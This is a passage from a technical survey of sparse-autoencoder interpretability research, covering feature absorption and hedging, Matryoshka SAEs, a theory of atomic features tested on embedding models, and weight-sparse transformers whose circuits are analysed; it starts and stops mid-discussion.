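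They also proved that each increase in absorption lowers the L1 penalty. If the specific feature is present on 5 percent of inputs and the general one on 25 percent, the average penalty falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Absorption similarly benefits SAEs without an L1 penalty, because a latent no longer needed for one feature can reduce the error on another.

The holes are sometimes only partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent still responded weakly to the combination, at 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred by itself 5 percent of the time, the general latent fell only to 0.67.

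Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and when fewer latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 for one design with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active, which means another latent had absorbed the first letter in about half of the cases that the probe classified correctly. The measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over.

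Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, but first-letter latents then fire more often on words that start with other letters. In SAEs with few active latents, these latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. The best number of active latents also varied by letter. It was around 30 to 50 for many letters, but for z, which is rare, it was the lowest available.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a related but different error, in which a general concept and its specific cases collapse into one shared direction. Suppose k specific features are active and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate entries cost kλ, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. One shared entry costs λ plus an error of kα². The shared entry is therefore cheaper when

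λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two features with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15 percent in all 30 cases tested. So the same features can appear as one latent or several, depending on a number the researcher chose.

### Setting the wrong sparsity level

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that the number of active latents has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low corrupts the features. Researchers usually choose this number by preference, trading accuracy against simplicity.

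In one experiment, SAEs with 50 latents were trained on data generated from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. With 11 active latents, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With 18, it mixed some of them but still got many right. With 5, every latent was wrong, because each one included parts of other features that tended to occur with its own. If two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

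With 5 active latents, the wrong dictionary also had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary made of the true features (4.88). Someone comparing SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, as most papers do, would have rejected the correct one. Starting training from the true features didn't help either. In a smaller example with two features active on average, a limit of 1.8 active latents was enough to make the SAE learn incorrect features.

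For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the correct number of active latents by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap, reasoning that mixing features makes the directions more alike. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. SAEs near that point were also the best at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, even on large models, so their latents may mix features.

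The value of 200 is less certain than the toy result. For some SAEs, the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of values, so overlap is more useful for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one. The toy features were also perpendicular, which guarantees that the correct dictionary has little overlap. If a network places related features close together, as the Einstein example suggests it might, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

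Still, these results suggest that too strict a limit may push every run towards the same mixtures, so different seeds could agree on the wrong features, as the previous section warned.

### Small dictionaries make a different mistake

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that small dictionaries often get general features wrong too. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, it can reduce its error by mixing a little of a missing feature into the latent for a related one.

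In the simplest case, an SAE had one latent for two features. The general feature was present on 25 percent of inputs, and the specific one on a fifth of those. The best single direction was the general feature plus about a quarter as much of the specific one. Tilting the direction slightly towards the specific feature improves reconstruction in proportion to the tilt when both features are present, but worsens it only in proportion to the square of the tilt when the general feature is alone, so some tilt always helps. Stronger sparsity doesn't prevent this, because the latent is active on the same inputs with or without the tilt.

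The team looked for the effect in Gemma-2-2B by adding new latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If the old latents had been compensating for missing features, they should lose the parts that the new latents represent. This happened most strongly in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and to some extent even at 65,536. In one case, when a new latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages, the old latent that lost the most was one for "rel", an attribute used in such links.

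Neither of the original explanations of feature splitting is fully right. The narrow latents of a large dictionary often contain general features that should be separate, while the broad latents of a small one contain pieces of specific features, so changing the dictionary's size replaces one error with the other.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The main repair is to train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, name their design after Russian nesting dolls. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activations without help, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors at each of the five sizes:

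loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group of latents and x̂₅ uses all of them. General features reduce the error on many inputs, so they tend to end up in the early groups.

This removes much of the incentive for absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "snake" is in a later one. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "snake", the full dictionary can still reconstruct s + n, but the first group can't represent the s part, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Training now has to weigh this extra error against the benefit of having one fewer active latent.

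The table compares Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The meta-SAE figures come from dictionaries of 36,864 latents, and the others come from dictionaries of 65,536 latents with an average of 40 active.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in latent directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |
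| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Their scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs' scores often declined. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words, including the name Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for female words, including "Lily", and a separate one for the name.

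This design reconstructs its input slightly less accurately, takes about 50 percent longer to train, and produces more hedging, the error that small dictionaries make. Each early group is in effect a small dictionary, so *Feature Hedging* describes the design as trading absorption for hedging. Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds them, so giving the early groups less weight can make the two partly cancel. In a toy example, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each group's weight to about three quarters of the next larger group's improved several scores, but no single setting can balance the two errors for every feature.

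### A better prior or a patch

Matryoshka SAEs plausibly have a better prior. Many concepts come in levels, as with punctuation marks and commas, and ordinary sparsity penalizes a general feature as redundant whenever a more specific one is present. The design also improved results that have little to do with first letters, which would be less likely if it were only a patch for one known failure.

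But the prior only loosely sorts features by how general they are. The early groups tend to learn whichever features reduce the error most, which also depends on how common and how strong a feature is. A rare general feature, such as chess openings, might land in the same late group as the Sicilian Defence. The loss would then not penalise the specific latent for absorbing the general one, because the two always contribute to the same reconstructions. Choosing the group boundaries at random during training should make this less likely, but Bussmann and colleagues found that it gave similar or slightly worse scores.

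The results are also weakest on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against the state of the board. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on these models, and somewhat worse when many latents were active. The models are small, and their features may contain fewer hierarchies, so these results don't cancel the gains on Gemma. But they suggest that the new preference helps with a particular kind of structure rather than bringing dictionaries closer to natural features in general. Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features across seeds or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

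## A theory that larger dictionaries recover fixed atomic features

Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss to protect general features from splitting. Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University argue that ordinary SAEs may not need this protection. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), they propose that a language model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. Larger dictionaries should recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. If so, a general feature that splits in a medium-sized dictionary should reappear in a large one.

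### The postulate and the first theorem

The theory rests on one assumption:

f(x) = Az(x), with at most K entries of z(x) above zero

f(x) is the list of d numbers that the model computes for an input x. The columns of A are the directions of M atoms, where M can be far larger than d, and z(x) gives each atom's nonnegative strength. The directions must not overlap so much that two different sparse codes could give the same activations. The exact condition is the lower half of the restricted isometry property described earlier. This condition still allows many atoms. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), shows that the number of features a layer can store in a form the next layer can easily read may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

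The first theorem compares A with any rival dictionary that meets the same condition on overlap and also reproduces f(x) exactly on every input. If the data are rich enough:

- No rival can manage with fewer than K active features per input, however many entries it has.
- A rival with the same number of entries and the same K is the same dictionary in a different order.
- A rival with fewer entries must use at least 2K active features on some inputs.

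The smallest example has three atoms in a plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with one active at a time. A dictionary with only the directions at 0 and 90 degrees still reproduces every input, but it needs both of them for the atom at 45 degrees, so the maximum number of active features rises from one to two. The increase is usually much larger. Another theorem in the paper implies that, for almost any large set of directions in 3,072 dimensions, removing a tenth of the entries would force some inputs to use more than 300 active features.

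"Rich enough" means that every combination of K atoms occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. This condition rules out the "blue square" entries from the first section. Every colour and shape there had the same strength, so a single direction could represent each combination. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, blue squares fill part of a plane, and no finite set of single directions can cover it.

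The theorem implies that two efficient sparse dictionaries must have the same directions, whereas two learners with the same natural latent may store it in different formats. This conclusion assumes that the network already uses a sparse linear format. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist, and that its strength could be a reason to doubt the assumption. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a separate theory with a similar name, which also derives a unique sparse description from conditions on how the network stores its features.

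### Why a small dictionary should still find atoms

Real SAEs have fewer latents than there are atoms, and their reconstructions are inexact. The second theorem, which the team calls the recovery principle, covers this case. Let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Suppose a dictionary has m entries, uses the correct K, and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It must then contain a close match for every atom with

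p ≥ C × T(m)

where C doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms. The reason is that a dictionary of m entries may have to accept an error of about the size of T(m) anyway. Getting a much more common atom wrong would add noticeably to that error, while a mistake about a rare atom could be lost in it. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test.

Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which shortens both their vocabulary and their descriptions. To describe a tree standing alone, though, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They would then have as many words as if they had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", but a longer description of the lone tree. This gives them a reason to prefer the ordinary words, provided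 that trees and sidewalks sometimes appear separately.

The theorem requires every atom to occur without each of the others in at least some fixed share of cases. If that share is tiny, C may be so large that the theorem guarantees little. The guarantee is also weak if the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, because the number of guaranteed atoms then grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary 32 times larger would have only about 5.7 times as many guaranteed atoms.

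SAEs did much better in simulations than the guarantee. The data came from 4,096 known atoms with eight active at a time, and the SAEs varied in size but all had the correct limit on active latents. In one representative setting, 94 to 96 percent of the latents in each smaller SAE had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger one.

A third theorem allows hierarchies, in which a specific atom occurs only with a general one. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents with the right pattern of activity for both, although their directions may differ from the true ones. This is consistent with the absorption of "snake" in the previous section, where the general latent "starts with S" didn't activate, because both features there always had strength 1. If "starts with S" has strength 0.3 and "snake" has 0.8, a latent that combines them equally contributes too much "starts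 with S", and the SAE can't subtract the excess because strengths can't be negative. The theorem excludes full absorption by assuming that strengths vary in this way, which may not be true of features in real models.

### Three tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in small dictionaries will persist in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share latents for atoms common in both datasets, and that large dictionaries will contain both general and specific features.

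Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These embedding models convert a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly so that search systems can compare texts. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest.

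For the first prediction, they paired latents one to one and required a cosine of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6 percent of directions for the Google model and 69.4 percent for the NVIDIA model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by activity instead gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent. The table compares persistence across sizes with agreement between two seeds for the Google model.

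| Latents | Matched in a same-sized run with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, moving to a larger dictionary loses only slightly more matches than changing the seed. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of size at that scale is variation between runs rather than splitting. The gap is far wider at 512 latents, so size matters more for the smallest dictionaries.

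The limit on active latents matters less for persistence. When the team retrained dictionaries of three sizes with 128 active latents, persistence fell in five of six cases and rose slightly in the other. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, it was still 58.7 percent for the Google model and 63.6 percent for the NVIDIA model.

For the second prediction, the team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full data and on four subsets, including one built from Wikipedia-based collections and one without them. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched across pairs of SAEs. Principal components computed from the same data matched at most 15 percent of the time, and usually about 1 percent, so similar data alone does not explain the overlap between SAEs. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because when two directions have almost the same variance, a small change in the data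 can rotate both. The full data also contains the four subsets, so some pairs of SAEs were trained on many of the same texts.

For the third prediction, the team used labels with known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species from kingdom down to genus. For each label, they chose the latent that detected it best on half of the examples and scored that latent on the other half. Average scores at every level, including the most general, were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The largest dictionary for the Google model also had apparent hierarchies that nobody had labelled in advance, such as food, then potatoes, then hash browns, or music, then jazz, then John Coltrane.

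A larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from, and the random dictionaries discussed earlier showed that picking the best of many latents can by itself produce a decent detector. Scoring on fresh examples removes flukes but not this advantage. For cities, the team also had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without them.

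### How a general feature can vanish and return

Having more latents to choose from can't explain why detection of some general features got worse before it got better. For words starting with "a", the best latent in the dictionary of 512 was active on 88 to 100 percent of test words in each of four groups: "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the best latent was active on all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39 percent of the words in the other groups, which had their own latents. In the dictionary of 131,072, a single latent was again active on 93 to 100 percent of the words in each group, and each group also had its own latent.

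Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call molecules, which are latents that combine several atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", all with strength 1, and every input is either a cat or a dog. The best dictionary then depends on how many latents it has for this family:

| Latents | What they represent | Active per input | Is one latent active on every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
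| 1 | mostly pet, with some cat and dog | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | No |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | Yes |

When the dictionary has only two latents, both still contain the direction for "pet", but neither has its pattern of activity. A latent with that pattern returns once there is room for all three atoms. The real dictionaries look similar to this example. In the one with 2,048 latents, the latent for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction.

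The last row needs two active latents per input. If the SAE may use only one, it can reconstruct a cat with a "pet + cat" latent but not with separate "pet" and "cat" latents, so even a larger dictionary won't recover the general feature. Allowing two active latents can also prevent the loss when the dictionary has only two latents. One can represent "pet + cat" and the other "dog − cat". A dog activates both and a cat only the first, so the first is active on every pet and the reconstruction is still exact.

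This helps explain why the dip disappeared when the team allowed 128 active latents at every size. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. In the original series the limit rose with the size, so the return of the "a" latent is better evidence about sparsity than about size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reached a similar conclusion from models that generate text, and also found that the effects of too strict a limit are hard to undo. On artificial data with an average of 11 active features, they started one SAE with 2 active latents and another with 20, then gradually moved both to 11. The SAE that started with 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started with 2 still had many wrong ones at the end.

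Molecules may also explain latents that respond to loosely related things. One latent in the Google model's dictionary of 4,096 was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, the Transformers toys and Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. The team rebuilt its direction from 17 of the 131,072 latents in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction had a cosine of 0.975 with the original, which means it explained 95 percent of the direction. The largest contributors were separate latents for the word "transform", the toys, the idea of change and electrical transformers. If the directions in the large dictionary were random, 17 chosen in the same way would explain only about a tenth of another random direction, so the latent really is close to a combination of latents in the large dictionary.

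But calling it a molecule assumes that the latents in the large dictionary are atoms. They could be mixtures too, since Leask and colleagues found parts inside the latents of a large GPT-2 dictionary. Peng and colleagues predict that directions will stop resembling each other once a dictionary has enough latents and the right limit on how many are active. Among the latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. Here too the number of active latents had doubled, so we can't tell whether that or the larger dictionary caused the drop.

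### A theory with the opposite prediction

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the older kind of SAE, which uses an L1 penalty. Under this penalty, an optimal dictionary can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. Either "dog" splits into breeds, or it stops firing on labradors.

With enough latents, a dictionary will also keep splitting features until each distinct direction in the data has its own latent, because an extra latent for a mixture lowers the penalty whenever that mixture occurs, as in the first section. Dorrell checked the first prediction on an SAE for GPT-2 and found that no pair among 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the rule. Pairs broke it only when the SAE processed other kinds of data, such as code or French text, or activations from other layers.

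The two sets of results are compatible. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize activation strength, so it gains nothing by replacing two active latents with one unless the limit on active latents is too tight. Peng and colleagues also count a general and a specific latent as a pair if the general one is active in at least roughly 70 percent of the specific one's cases, while Dorrell's rule concerns hierarchies without exceptions. But if both theories are right, whether a growing dictionary settles on atoms or keeps splitting depends on how the researcher imposes sparsity. This is a reason to doubt that the atoms are natural, because a natural feature should still appear when the researcher switches from one reasonable method to another.

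### How far the evidence reaches

Embedding models may be a favourable case for the theory. An embedding model summarises each text in one list of numbers, while a text generator has a separate list for every token and also uses it to predict what comes next. Gerasimov and colleagues found that repeatable latents became more common in GPT-2's later layers, and an embedding comes from the end of a network. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test their predictions.

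A latent can also pass the matching threshold of 0.7 without being an atom. In the pet example, "pet + cat" has a cosine of 0.707 with "cat", and "pet + dog" has the same cosine with "dog", so both mixtures would count as persistent when the dictionary grows from two latents to three. Matching by activity doesn't help, since "pet + cat" and "cat" are active on the same inputs. The figure of about 70 percent therefore shows that directions stay similar as the dictionary grows, but some of them may be molecules that were replaced by their closest atom.

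At 32,768 latents, 52 percent of the Google model's directions and 61 percent of the NVIDIA model's failed to persist. According to the theory, these mostly represent rare atoms or mixtures. This is supported by dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, where a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92 percent of comparisons. But common latents also get more training data, so we would expect them to be more repeatable even if there were no atoms.

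The tests of size and training data each compare dictionaries of the same model, so a shared latent could still be specific to that model. The team also compared the two models with each other, and about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest dictionaries matched by activity. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the paper, makes a separate prediction about this comparison.

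The postulate may be wrong, or true of only some features, because it gives every atom a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an SAE will split a feature that needs two or more dimensions, because each latent can supply only one. This kind of splitting wouldn't end with the recovery of atoms. The theorems also consider only dictionaries whose directions don't overlap too much, and ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this. For example, an SAE can learn separate entries for "blue", "square" and "blue square", which breaks the condition.

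### Which instability results it explains

The theory explains well why small dictionaries are incomplete, since they have room for only the most common atoms. It also explains why the broad latents in small dictionaries contain pieces of specific features, and why SAEs trained on general text can lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, which is rare in such text. Finally, it explains why latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, because molecules can regroup before they separate into atoms.

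The theory explains disagreement between seeds less well. Agreement should fall as dictionaries grow and reach rarer atoms, and it did in these experiments. But the theorem guarantees nothing about the rest of the dictionary, so two runs could share 30 percent of their latents or 80 percent without contradicting it. The theory also doesn't explain why about 8 percent of the latents in the GPT-2 experiments stayed unstable however long training continued. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that these latents are different ways of dividing up the same plane. If so, they belong to features with more than one dimension, which the postulate excludes.

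Absorption in text generators is also unresolved. Chanin and colleagues found more of it in larger dictionaries, whereas this theory predicts that general features eventually return as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues can reply that those SAEs had too few active latents, and the estimate of about 200 active latents for two small language models supports this. But in the spelling experiments, allowing more active latents also made the first-letter latents fire on words that started with other letters. A direct test would enlarge the dictionary for a text generator while keeping the limit on active latents near 200, and check whether the general latents fire again on the words they had missed without also firing on wrong ones.

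## Adding a second constraint: sparse connections between features

Every dictionary so far has relied on the assumption that few features are active at once. This constrains when features occur but not how the network uses them. A second constraint limits how many other features each feature can affect. Leo Gao regards it as the next step in improving a crude guess, and he and a team at OpenAI have trained language models that satisfy it.

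### Three kinds of sparsity

Gao distinguishes three kinds of sparsity:

| Kind | What is limited | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | How many features are active on one input | SAEs | Which features affect which |
| Circuit sparsity | How many others each feature is connected to | Jacobian SAEs | How often features are active |
| Weight sparsity | How many of the network's weights are nonzero | Weight-sparse transformers | Whether ordinary networks have the same features |

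If we treat the neurons of a weight-sparse network as its features, weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity, because neurons can directly affect each other only through nonzero weights.

Sparse activations do not guarantee sparse connections between features. Suppose two successive layers have 1,000 features each, with 10 active at a time. On any one input, at most 100 pairs of active features can interact. But other inputs involve other pairs, so describing all the connections may take a million numbers.

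Superposition adds connections that serve no purpose. If the network only has to pass on the three colours from the first section unchanged, the ideal circuit has three connections, one for each colour. But the colours' directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, so a reading along any one of them also picks up −0.5 times each of the other two colours, which makes nine nonzero connections. The six extra ones, called interference weights, exist only because three directions can't all be perpendicular in a plane.

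*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The team replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the layer using sparse latents. They wrote out all of the direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

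Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (natural-log units), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million connections, or 17 for every parameter in the original model. Sparse latents therefore didn't produce a short description of the computation, even with most of the interference removed. The team suspects that a better set of features would need fewer connections.

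### What sparse connections can distinguish

Suppose two features each feed a different neuron in the next layer. Along the original axes, this takes two nonzero weights. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in the first section, each neuron needs a weight from both axes, which makes four. Unlike a preference for sparse activations, a preference for few nonzero weights therefore selects the original features however often they occur together.

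The preference for sparse connections can also lead to mixtures. If the next layer uses only the sum of the two features, a single axis for the sum needs one weight, while separate axes need two. Weight sparsity then favours the mixture even if the features rarely occur together. The mixture is a mistake if features should describe the input, but perhaps not if they should describe the computation.

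### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each step still computed an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a removed connection could return if it became useful.

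The team also made the activations mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero. Some sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse. They left one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token, so that the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens commonly follow which.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. They defined a node as a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and gave each node an on-off switch. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training data, so it provides no information about the current input. The team then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible. They usually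 aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the correct answer.

At any given task loss, a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the network's performance on that circuit's task.

Part of the advantage may come from the team's main measure of circuit size, the number of edges (nonzero weights between nodes). In a dense model, 10 neurons that read from 10 channels have 100 edges, while in a sparse model they may have only a handful. A sparse model's circuits can therefore count as smaller even if they contain just as many nodes.

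In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead of edges in models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies with the task.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

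In the simplest circuit that the OpenAI team describes, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
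2. A later attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Attention heads compare a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copy values mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Here the query is constant, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type, and the sign of the copied value determines which closing mark becomes more likely.

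The team checked that the query is constant by measuring the model's loss on ordinary code. Removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147 nats per token, while replacing it with a fixed number raised the loss by only 0.000026. The fixed number thus avoids about 82 percent of the increase caused by removing the query, even outside the task. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges in total, of which this task uses 9. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

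The two neurons are roughly the sum and the difference of "double mark" and "single mark", much like "cat+car" and "cat−car" in the first section. The two marks never occupy the same position, so a preference for sparse activations would favour a separate feature for each. But the head has to detect where the string opened and, separately, which mark opened it. This takes two weights if the features are the sum and the difference, and four if each mark has its own feature. Sparse activations and sparse connections can therefore favour different features, and here the mixtures seem to describe what the network does better.

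A second circuit provides a stronger test because it can be used to predict the model's mistakes. The model's task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that it did, even when they ran the whole network.

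The three circuits that the team interpreted by hand were favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple. The team spent about a day on each and removed unnecessary nodes that the automatic procedure had left in. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Whether the circuits are the model's own

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. Drori showed this with a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" if it contains a male name and "when" if it contains a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, where the continuations are "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

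Pruning also changed what nodes did. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, it spread its attention evenly over all the words, and the circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded only to names. Another node was positive for male names in the full model, but in the circuit it was negative for female names.

A third test used sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the first person's gender. Drori pruned the model using only pairs of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by detecting the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81 percent of same-gender pairs, where only the first method works. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss found the second method. Those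 runs differed only in their random seed and the order of the data, so pruning can find different circuits even within one sparse model.

These results don't carry over directly to the quotation-mark circuit. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues also tested individual nodes by hand, though they acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on another input. Drori blames the pruning procedure rather than weight-sparse training.

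A test without pruning is therefore useful. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. They tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. The rule passed if the first restoration repaired at least 75 percent of the damage and the second repaired at most 25 percent.

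In the OpenAI team's sparse model, 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights had a reliable short description, as did 9.6 percent in one of Drori's sparse models. The figure was 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture and training data as Drori's, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M. Weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to describe, but the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. This is good evidence that sparse training makes the parts of a network easier to describe, and it doesn't depend on choosing a task first. However, at least 85 percent of the sampled weights in each sparse model had no reliable short description.

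### Size, cost and links to dense models

When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero in a network of fixed size, its predictions got worse and its circuits got smaller. When they enlarged the network without increasing the number of nonzero weights, its predictions improved and its circuits still got smaller. The larger network can represent everything the smaller one can, so we would expect it to predict better even if sparse connections did not suit the computation.

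The team also found that sparser weights made the residual stream's activations sparser. This is modest evidence for activation sparsity, since it arose partly as a by-product of a different constraint. But models with more nonzero weights tended to do better on a second measure of simplicity, which was how well their circuits survived when the team replaced each node's range of values with just two levels.

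Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the extra computation comes from inefficient hardware use and training, which have little to do with whether the constraint is natural. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from zeros scattered among them, and the training method leaves many neurons unused. Gao considers the figure pessimistic because the team put little effort into efficiency, but doesn't expect the method to match the training of frontier models. The team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

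They therefore tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translation in both directions. They also ran hybrid models that began in one model and finished in the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

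In one experiment, the team gave the models a double-quoted string and set the sparse model's quote-type classifier to its value for a single-quoted string. When they used a bridge to translate this change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. In another experiment, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of producing a colon also rose, but less steeply.

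This shows that a node in a sparse model can correspond to something a dense model uses. But these are two hand-picked nodes in four-layer models, and the sparse model had been trained to imitate the dense one. We can't tell from this experiment whether a sparse model trained independently would have developed the same nodes.

### Sparse connections without a new model

Another approach leaves the network as it is and looks for features with sparse connections between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the input x of an MLP layer and another on its output y. They measure the connections with the Jacobian J, a table whose entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in output latent i for a small change in input latent j. The loss is

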